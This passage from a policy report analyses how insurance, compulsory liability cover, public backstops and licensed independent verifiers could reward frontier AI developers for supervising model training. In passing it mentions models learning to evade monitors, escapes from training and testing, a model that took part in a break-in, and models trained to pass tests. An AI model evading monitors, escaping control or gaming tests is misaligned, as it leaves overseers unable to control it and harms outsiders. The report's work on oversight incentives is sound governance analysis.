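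The government could cover the largest losses itself. Livesay (2025) reports in *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* that RAND, a research organisation, thinks the market's limits justify exploring federal support and wants the government to collect incident data as part of it. Woods and Moore opposed such support in 2019, when insurers were eager to sell but had too few buyers. They also reported the objection that taxpayers would rescue companies that had neglected basic security.

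An insurer can also have a reason to encourage more care when its clients are connected. If it covers both a hospital and the hospital's software supplier, better security at the supplier can prevent claims from both. The insurer would therefore consider the benefit to the hospital, which the supplier alone would ignore. This could correct part of an externality, though none of the nine underwriters mentioned it.

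### Are fire, boiler and motor insurance better guides?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. There is little data on AI accidents, AI systems are even harder to assess than computer networks, and experts don't agree on which precautions work. Insurers might then help AI companies limit their legal liability without making their systems safer. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and common enough for insurers to count. They prefer rules that require AI companies to report incidents and test their systems.

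Defenders point to older kinds of insurance. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurers rewarded safer building methods. All three work in AI insurance, so they have an interest in the comparison. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a more recent case, in which rising premiums led owners of commercial buildings to install new roofs and make other improvements.

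| Type of insurance | How insurers learn what works | Can an inspector see the precaution? | Can one event hit many clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Very large numbers of crashes | Partly, since driving habits are harder to see than the car | Rarely |
| Fire | Many fires, and tests of materials | Usually | Yes, as in the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 |
| Boilers | Engineering tests and inspections | Usually | Rarely |
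| Cyber | Incomplete claims data | Partly, and settings can change at any time | Yes |

Boiler insurance is the most useful comparison for rare accidents. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, combined insurance with regular inspections. Its inspectors could identify a dangerous boiler by looking for corrosion and testing whether the metal withstood pressure, without needing thousands of explosions to learn from. The company now sells cyber insurance, and one insurer in Romanosky and colleagues' sample used Hartford's prices as a guide.

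Much of the disagreement about AI insurance is over whether engineering tests can replace data on past losses. Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt third parties. These accidents also have the least data, which is why Schwarcz and Wolff are so doubtful.

AI risk may be easier to price than cyber risk in one respect, because some AI accidents involve no attacker. A faulty practice task, for example, doesn't change to avoid detection. But a model, unlike a boiler, might learn to evade a monitor. Insurers would also need a test that predicts AI accidents as reliably as a pressure test predicts boiler explosions, and no such test exists yet for the supervision of AI training.

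### When can an underwriter price a practice?

The experience of these industries suggests six conditions:

1. The insurer can check the practice at a reasonable cost, and can tell if the client stops.
2. Claims data, experiments or engineering tests show how much the practice reduces losses among otherwise similar clients.
3. The practice keeps working for long enough that last year's evidence is a fair guide to next year's risk.
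4. The policy covers the losses that the practice prevents, and the discount, or access to cover, is worth more to the client than the practice costs.
5. Competitors can't easily win clients by asking fewer questions.
6. The insurer could survive a single event that hit many of its clients at once.

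## Can insurers price the oversight of frontier AI developers?

An insurer can reward closer supervision only if its policy covers the losses that supervision prevents. As of late 2026, the cover insurers sell for AI risks is tiny compared with the losses a frontier developer could cause. Two of the main writers on the subject want to make much larger cover compulsory but disagree about which problem this would solve.

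### What can a developer buy?

Frontier developers already carry ordinary corporate insurance, such as general liability and cyber policies. A few insurers also sell AI-specific cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted in October 2026. At its annualised revenue of May 2026, Anthropic takes in $50 million in about nine hours.

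Start-ups are trying to provide the missing cover. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has backing from the Lloyd's of London market. Testudo, a British firm, also has ties to Lloyd's. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, who has an interest in describing a large unmet demand, told the Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it.

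Anthropic gives a similar warning in the registration statement for its planned share offering. In passages that National Law Review quotes, the company writes that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list a wide range of risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that an insurer has turned Anthropic away.

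Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can now use them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called such exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

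Most policies don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. American courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the client's favour, as Trout notes, so silent policies may pay for many small accidents. But Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude several kinds of catastrophe: warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

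### How large would the policy have to be?

A fair premium equals what the insurer expects to pay out, leaving aside its expenses and profit. In the invented case, closer supervision costs $60 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The table assumes that an accident always uses up the policy's full limit.

| Policy limit | Fair premium without closer supervision | Fair premium with it | Discount |
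|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $6 billion | $120 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

A discount on Munich Re's largest policy would pay for less than 1% of the cost of the supervision. The discount would cover the whole cost only if the policy limit were $6 billion or more.

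Even a $10 billion policy might not be enough, because a liability insurer pays only what its client owes. The developer in the hypothetical case expects to bear 30% of any loss, so its insurer would expect to pay $3 billion after an accident. Closer supervision would then reduce the fair premium from $60 million to $30 million, saving the developer the same amount it would have saved without insurance. The developer would have to be liable for the whole loss to earn a $100 million discount.

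Inaccurate pricing can weaken this incentive. If the insurer covers the full $3 billion but credits the developer with only half of the reduction in risk, the discount falls to $15 million, so the developer has less reason to supervise closely than it would without insurance.

But without insurance, the optimistic developer described earlier expects closer supervision to save it only $3 million. A $15 million discount is five times as much, even though the insurer has priced the risk badly. Insurance can therefore make a developer that was neglecting the risk more careful.

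### Trout's test

Trout bases his analysis in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* on this idea. He works for AIUC, which did not fund the research; the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it. He first asks why companies in an industry take too little care, and then whether insurers can increase that care by more than moral hazard reduces it. If companies already took the right amount of care, an insurer could only make things worse.

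Trout finds the most potential for insurers in rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Insurers have less to add for frequent, visible mistakes, because customers already punish the developer for those. But people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and managers may leave their jobs long before a rare catastrophe happens. A premium replaces that distant, uncertain loss with a yearly bill. Insurers also have more practice at thinking about disasters, partly because regulators require it. European rules make an insurer hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

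Insurers can also help when developers are racing each other, though a premium discount alone may do little. If the premium matches a developer's expected liability, the developer faces the same choice between safety and speed as before. But an insurer that covers several rivals has no stake in which one wins, so it can demand the same safeguards from all of them. Trout expects this to produce a minimum level of safety, which may still be below the efficient level.

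A shared insurer also has a reason to pay for research. Each developer worries that rivals will copy its methods, but an insurer that covers them all benefits from the copying. American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout acknowledges that insurers rarely cooperate in this way.

The evidence from pollution fits this pattern. Studies that Trout cites suggest that insurance reduces accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, it helps a little at best and sometimes makes companies less careful. The comparison with AI is loose, because an inspector can test a storage tank for leaks much more easily than a training run for flaws.

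### Can the developers pay for the harm?

Economists usually justify compulsory insurance by pointing to judgment-proof companies, which can't pay for all the harm they cause. Such a company has little reason to buy insurance, because the cover would mostly protect its victims. If the law requires it to buy cover and the premium reflects its precautions, the company has to consider losses it could otherwise ignore.

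Trout tests whether frontier developers are in this position by imagining a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because he thinks it is the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 and could clearly have paid. Among the start-ups, OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, and Anthropic, worth about $60 billion, might have survived by raising more money, but smaller companies would probably have gone bankrupt.

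This conclusion surprised Trout, because his earlier work had treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. He also asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run them no differently, and blames the race for market share and the founders' optimism instead. The thought experiment is only an appeal to intuition, but the financial argument has become stronger since he wrote, at least for Anthropic, whose reported valuation has passed $900 billion.

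Weil still stresses that the largest harms would exceed any developer's assets. He is a law professor at the University of Houston and a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. He sits on the board of Principles of Intelligence and advises legislators on AI policy.

The two views are compatible because they concern losses of different sizes. A company worth $900 billion can probably pay $20 billion, but it can't pay for a $16 trillion disaster like COVID-19. Insurers can't either, since Trout reports that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital to cover every risk they insure. So private insurance can do least about judgment-proofness for the largest losses, where the problem is most serious.

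Weil concedes that an insurer facing such a disaster has no more at stake than a paid auditor. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, halving a 0.1% yearly risk was worth $500 million a year to society, but it would be worth only $10 million a year to an insurer with $20 billion to lose. A well-run insurer would therefore not offer a discount big enough to pay for $60 million of supervision, however much the policy nominally covers.

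Weil therefore wants insurers to price the "insurable layer", his term for the harms that private capital can pay for. He expects this to reduce larger risks as well, because the same precautions often prevent both. For example, containing a model more tightly during tests could prevent a costly break-in as well as a far more dangerous escape. The overlap is plausible but incomplete, and an insurer has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that helps only against catastrophes it doesn't cover.

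### Compulsory cover

In July 2026 Weil proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims. Insurers would assess each developer's safety using their own specialists or outside evaluators. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much, so it would have much more to lose from a mistake than an auditor that a developer chooses and pays.

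Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk sooner if the developer began a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or found that a model had capabilities beyond those already tested. Weil thinks Congress could add the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would make the largest developers hire independent verifiers.

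The duty to insure is a mandate because a developer can't lawfully operate without cover, while the premium is an incentive because the developer can choose to supervise less and pay more. But if insurers refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, that safeguard becomes mandatory too. For example, if insurance is compulsory and the only insurer requires a monitor on every training run, monitoring is also compulsory. Weil accepts that price can have a similar effect, and considers it appropriate for a developer that can't afford its premium to slow down or change direction.

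Trout also favours compulsory cover but warns against a broad requirement to carry about $100 million for all kinds of AI accident. Insurers would compete for this business by charging low prices, learn about the risk only as claims came in, and exclude catastrophes if they could.

He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would probably share its parent's optimism and have little reason to challenge it.

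Some evidence supports compulsory insurance in other industries. Trout cites a 2019 study by Judson Boomhower, which found that oil and gas companies in Texas caused less environmental damage after the state required them to insure or post a bond. But many of those companies were small enough to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy, a problem Trout considers less important for the largest AI developers.

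Trout's other difficulty is finding insurers to sell the policies. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He thinks nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. Technology companies usually pay less, 0.3% to 3% of the limit, for cover against errors in their products and services.

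Governments could overcome this by encouraging the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, governments could require insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. Trout prefers a mutual because it returns its surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them.

Either arrangement would probably create a monopoly, whereas Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate. Cyber insurance gives Trout some support, since competition led underwriters to ask fewer questions. Under negligence law, though, courts often judge a company's care partly by what its competitors do, so a monopoly insurer could limit claims by discouraging the whole industry from adopting better precautions. Trout argues that strict liability would reduce this temptation, because developers would have to pay for accidents whatever the industry's standards.

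### Can an insurer set the price without past accidents?

Suppose the developer in the invented case had to buy a $2 billion policy at 8% of the limit, or $160 million a year. If the insurer charged four times the expected loss of $40 million, halving the risk would halve the premium, and the $80 million saved would pay for closer supervision. But if the insurer charged the expected loss plus a fixed $120 million because the risk was so uncertain, halving the risk would save only $20 million.

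Weil hopes such charges will encourage openness. He would have insurers charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate, which he likens to a tax on opacity. Under that rule, good supervision records could earn a developer a larger discount than the supervision itself, since they might reduce the $120 million charge. The records could also help people who sue the developer, so an insurer would need to offer a discount for them that exceeds what they add to its expected claims.

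Nuclear power gives the best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little accident data. A 1981 study calculated that American insurers' premiums implied one serious reactor accident in every 400 years of operation. The leading government report, from 1975, had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. However, the 1981 study came out two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which may already have raised the premiums.

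Nuclear insurers also distinguish between good and bad plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that covers the industry, employs nuclear engineers to inspect and rate each site, and can add a surcharge to the site's premium. Its ratings broadly agree with government inspectors' reports. But a reactor's design changes slowly, while a frontier developer may release several models a year.

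Insurers have done much worse with risks they never considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew cover or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers also failed to foresee how much COVID-19 lockdowns would interrupt business, although life insurers, which had planned for epidemics, coped fairly well.

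Trout concludes that insurers can handle a risk once they have recognised it, even if they can't measure it precisely. The incidents of 2026 made escapes during training and testing a recognised risk, but insurers can't determine from them how often a well-supervised developer will have one.

### What do underwriters examine today?

Hindustan Times reports that underwriters often test AI systems in simulations to estimate their error rates. This works well for a policy that covers a chatbot's errors, because the insurer can run thousands of conversations and count the wrong answers. But the tests give only indirect evidence of how the developer supervised training. Two models could make the same number of everyday mistakes even if only one developer had vetted its practice tasks.

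Weil suggests basing premiums on a model's training compute, its capability and safety test results, and how widely the developer deploys it, but this information has similar gaps. Closer monitoring can use more compute without changing the other measures much, so a careful developer could pay higher premiums unless the insurer treats that compute separately.

Trout acknowledges that insurers will struggle to compare how careful developers are, and may base premiums mainly on the size of the business and the industries that use its products. Such premiums would still discourage developers from releasing products too quickly or too widely, but they would not reward closer oversight.

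Insurers could get around this by making a practice a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor login. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For training, insurers could require a monitor on every reinforcement-learning run and the right to inspect the logs. An underwriter could check compliance without knowing exactly how much monitoring reduces the risk. But a developer would have little reason to agree to this for a small policy unless the law or a large customer required the cover.

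Insurance could also discourage developers from admitting mistakes. Venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny cover to executives over safety problems that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. Staff might not report problems if they knew that doing so could leave their executives uninsured. An insurer would do better to reward prompt reports and deny cover for problems that executives had hidden.

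### Sharing the largest losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows how private and shared cover can fit together. Congress passed it because electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The current scheme has two layers of cover and a limit:

1. **Private insurance.** Each nuclear site carries $500 million of liability cover.
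2. **Shared assessments.** If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion.
3. **A public limit.** The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, or about $15.5 billion. Congress would decide how to compensate victims for anything more.

If a nuclear accident cost $10 billion, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the reactor owners would contribute $100 million for each reactor. Weil suggests a similar system of shared liability for frontier developers, which would make more assets available to pay a judgment.

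The scheme would change who benefits from supervision. If five developers shared every loss above $500 million equally, each would owe $1.9 billion after a $10 billion accident. By supervising more closely, the developer in the invented case would save $19 million a year in expected payments, plus $5 million in premiums if its insurer priced the risk accurately. That total of $24 million is less than the $30 million it would save without the scheme. Its four rivals would together save $76 million a year.

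Those rivals would have good reason to police the careless company. American nuclear operators do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and pressures weak performers. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. But the operators founded the institute only after Three Mile Island in 1979, although Congress had introduced the shared assessments in 1975. The assessments alone were apparently not enough to make them police each other.

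Private coverage may also stay small. Trout notes that American Nuclear Insurers' maximum coverage has barely grown since 1957 after inflation, despite decades of profitable business. If AI insurance followed the same path, developers or taxpayers would have to pay most of the cost of a large accident.

### Would a public backstop make developers less careful?

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover part of the largest AI losses. The main American precedent is the programme that Congress created in 2002, after insurers stopped covering terrorism. Under its 2019 terms, federal help begins when insured losses from an attack exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays its own losses, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance concerned. The government then pays 80% of the remaining loss, until combined payments by insurers and the government reach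 $100 billion for the year.

The government charges nothing in advance for this protection. It can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on commercial policies, but careful and careless clients pay at the same rate. Trout cites evidence that the programme made insurers less careful than similar schemes in other countries did.

In the hypothetical case, a free government backstop would eliminate most of the insurance discount for closer supervision. Suppose the developer were liable for the whole $10 billion and fully insured. If the insurer paid the first $500 million and 20% of the rest, it would pay $2.4 billion and the government would pay $7.6 billion. The fair discount for closer supervision would fall from $100 million to $24 million, less than the $60 million the supervision would cost.

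The government could correct this by charging for its share. A fair public premium would fall by $76 million if the developer supervised more closely, restoring the full incentive. Trout compares this charge to a Pigouvian tax. But he points out that governments find such premiums hard to set, citing federal flood insurance as an example.

Refusing to create a backstop wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because developers might still expect a rescue. A government would probably help the victims of a catastrophe, and it might prop up an industry it considered vital to national security. Trout argues that the nuclear and terrorism schemes partly reduced this problem, because a clear promise of public help persuaded private companies to take on more of the risk.

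The point at which public cover starts therefore strongly affects how much it weakens a developer's incentive to take care. Cover that started at $500 million would pay for losses that a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay itself. Cover that started only after the developer had exhausted its insurance and its own assets would weaken that incentive much less, because the developer could not have paid those losses anyway.

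## Who checks that the rewarded supervision took place?

An insurer that offers a discount for closer supervision needs evidence that the developer provides that supervision. So does an agency paying a subsidy for it, or a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. The developer keeps the records, so someone with no stake in a favourable answer has to verify that the supervision took place, and that person needs something definite to check.

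### What can a reward depend on?

A government can tie a reward to the money a developer spends, the procedures it follows, the tests its models pass or the harm it avoids. Avoiding harm matters most to society but is the hardest of these to reward. In the invented case, closer supervision raises the chance of a year without a $10 billion accident from 98% to 99%. A bonus for each accident-free year would have to exceed $3 billion to supply the missing $30 million, and a developer that skipped the closer supervision would still collect it 98% of the time.

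| Reward depends on | What an outsider can confirm | How a developer could collect it without supervising better |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Payroll and computing bills | Relabel ordinary training as supervision |
| Procedures followed | Whether a monitor ran, and when staff reviewed its alerts | Review the alerts carelessly |
| Tests passed | The scores, if the outsider runs the tests | Train the model for the tests |
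| Harm avoided | Whether a known accident happened | Be lucky, or conceal an accident |

Procedures are usually the most practical choice, because they leave dated records and include steps that are never billed, such as pausing a training run. But it is hard to judge the quality of supervision from these records. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed practice tasks, and a log would have recorded only that someone had reviewed the warnings.

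### A bonus for every hour of review

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why paying for the measurable part of a job can lead workers to neglect the rest. One of their examples is a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity.

In the simplest version of their argument, a worker divides her time between two tasks and doesn't mind which she does. If her employer pays more for an hour on the first task than for an hour on the second, she spends all her time on the first. An employer who can't measure the second task can't pay for it, so any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary and rely on the care people take without a bonus.

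Suppose the government pays a developer $775 for each hour of expert review, up to 40,000 hours a year. In the worked example, the full bonus of $31 million would be enough to make closer supervision worthwhile. But the review hours account for only $6 million of the $60 million cost, and most of the rest comes from delay. The developer could buy the hours, ignore what the reviewers found and release its models on time.

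| Per year | Full supervision | Review hours only |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | $31 million | $31 million |
| Accident losses avoided | $30 million | $0 |
| Cost | $60 million | $6 million |
| Net gain | $1 million | $25 million |

The last column assumes that a review nobody acts on prevents no accidents. A larger bonus would not change the developer's choice, because it would add the same amount to both columns. Requiring the developer to run monitors as well would raise the cost of the cheaper option to $17 million, but the developer would still earn $14 million from it.

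The payment therefore has to depend on the expensive part too. An outsider could check when a reviewer flagged a practice task, when the developer withdrew it and who approved the repair. If the developer received the $31 million only when all these records were in order, it could not earn the money just by buying hours.

The reviewers' judgement would remain hard to measure. A second reviewer could grade a random sample of cases without seeing the first verdict. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. A developer could pay its reviewers a salary that doesn't depend on how many cases they close or when the model comes out.

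### Private verifiers under public licence

Most governments lack the staff to do such checks at a frontier developer. One alternative is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government approves to assess AI developers or their models. The idea draws on the "regulatory markets" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In Weil's summary of her proposal, governments license private regulators and hold them to public safety standards, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Supporters expect competing private bodies to understand the technology better than a government agency would and to update their methods faster.

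Hadfield would make oversight compulsory, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make it optional and reward developers for accepting it. Private bodies would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Liability protection given for meeting a stated standard is called a safe harbour.

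Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and he thinks an AI developer similarly can't answer for everything people do with a general-purpose technology. He also considers lawsuits an inefficient way to compensate victims, because only about half the money awarded reaches them.

Ball's safe harbour would not cover every accident. He writes that few people would dispute a developer's liability if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside the protection for the same reason. He also wants oversight to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so a verifier could examine research prototypes like the main one in that incident.

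A safe harbour is worth little to a developer that expects to bear little of the loss from accidents. In the invented case, a developer without closer supervision expects to bear 30% of accident losses, or $60 million a year. If certification required closer supervision and brought complete immunity, the developer would spend $60 million on supervision and bear no losses, so it would break even before paying the verifier. If it expected to bear 45% of losses, going without closer supervision would cost it $90 million, and certification would save it $30 million. Above 60%, the developer would choose closer supervision even without a safe harbour. Immunity therefore changes the decision only between 30% and 60%, and in that range the victims lose their compensation.

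Weil adds that a liability shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. A developer immune from liability would save nothing by taking a cheap precaution that the certifier had overlooked.

### From a liability shield to a piece of evidence

Ball's former employer Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored California's SB 813, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The March 2025 version of the bill offered "civil immunity" for harm from a model that an approved private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill then stalled in committee, and its author rewrote it in January 2026 without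 the presumption.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Nobody has to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

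This is too weak to change the decision in the invented case, where the developer would only break even under complete immunity. An audit could also hurt the developer that paid for it. AB 1405, a companion law signed the same day, requires audit reports to list remedies for any deficiencies, and a victim's lawyer could ask why the developer hadn't applied them.

SB 813 may not apply to training at all. Its criteria for approving IVOs refer to a system or model "in operation", and the audits it defines cover the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a safety framework, so an auditor could check a promise to monitor training, but only if the framework contained one.

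AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, having a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, or assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. From 1 January 2029, auditors will have to register before conducting a covered AI audit in California.

Newsom sped up both laws when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The state must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. California therefore had no approved IVOs in late 2026. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for work on the auditor registry.

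### Towards compulsory verification

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices. Newsom released the resulting report on 18 November. It recommends independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

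The recommendations would replace SB 813's weak reward with a mandate. Verifiers would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under SB 813, IVOs send the state only an annual report on their methods, funding and governance, and may remove trade secrets from it. The recommendations have no legal force, and California's legislators can't introduce new bills until 7 December.

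A law Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot lasting several years. According to Weil, certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The value of this reward will therefore depend largely on how a court treats the first certified company. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the model.

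The federal FRONTIER Act, still a bill in late 2026, would go further than Connecticut's law. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

### Will developers shop for a lenient verifier?

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that checks it. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling securities shopped around for a favourable rating, so agencies competing for their business were under pressure to be lenient. He expects IVOs that depend on repeat business to behave the same way.

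SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result of an assessment. A developer therefore can't pay an assessor a bonus for a pass, but after a fail it can still hire a different one the next year.

Supporters of IVOs reply that the state can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each paying it $2 million a year. If it fails a careless developer, it loses that client and keeps $8 million. If it passes the developer, it keeps all $10 million unless the state finds out and revokes its licence. Counting only one year's fees, the verifier can expect to earn more by being lenient if the chance of discovery is below 20%. For a verifier with two clients, the threshold is 50%. There are few frontier developers, so more competition between verifiers would leave each with fewer clients and less to lose.

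Weil doubts that the state could reliably detect leniency, because verifiers are hired to supply expertise the state lacks, and an agency would need much of that expertise to second-guess their technical judgements. This objection is a little too strong, since rechecking a sample takes fewer experts than assessing every developer, but the agency would still need some experts of its own.

Another reply is that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products, and people widely trust it. Weil answers that buyers want a safe toaster because it might burn them, whereas many people an AI accident could hurt are not the developer's customers. UL also began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money if it made mistakes. Weil would therefore have insurers do the checking under compulsory liability cover.

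Even a verifier with good intentions may depend on the company it examines. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). This doesn't show that METR softened its findings. But the access was worth about 1.3% of the $31 million subsidy in the invented case, so a government that paid for supervision could easily afford to pay for the check too.

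### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in India. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and could choose and pay them directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories that tested a different arrangement.

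About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a separate team to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

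The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical variation between factories). The worst polluters made most of the reduction, probably because they now had more reason to fear the regulator. Accurate reports would presumably have achieved less if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories received them all together. It also concerned pollution, which the second team could measure again with the same instruments. Two competent experts might disagree about whether an AI developer reviewed its practice tasks carefully, so rechecking that review would be less conclusive than rechecking monitoring logs.

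The figures still suggest how much the choice of auditor could matter. If AI auditors caught cheats only as often as the old system in Gujarat caught polluters, about 12% of developers that skipped the agreed supervision would fail their audits. That is too few to deter cheating under the procurement clause described earlier, which, with triple damages, requires a detection rate of about 33%. Cutting false passes by 80% would raise the detection rate to about 82%.

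California's November recommendations contain part of this design. The state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that a developer couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. The recommendations also include a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the money would go to the public computing cluster CalCompute, not to a central fund for paying auditors.

Random assignment also has drawbacks in AI, because few organisations can examine a frontier developer and a new auditor needs months to learn its systems. The state could keep each auditor in place for two or three years and then assign another at random. It would also have to exclude auditors that advise the developer or depend on it for funding or free computing.

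### The promises of September 2026

Developers have offered some access without being legally required to. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment.

An embedded evaluator could be especially useful for checking training-time supervision, because they would work alongside staff and could inspect alerts and training jobs while the jobs were still running. Someone who tests only the finished model can't see which alerts staff dismissed months earlier. The evaluator could also report whether the developer took steps that a bonus per hour of review doesn't reward, such as stopping to repair a faulty task.

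These advantages depend on what the developer lets the evaluator see and publish. For example, the outside investigation of the July break-in did not cover the earlier warnings because of limits OpenAI set. That investigation was temporary and came before the September pledge. As of late November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was known to have published a report from an embedded evaluator.

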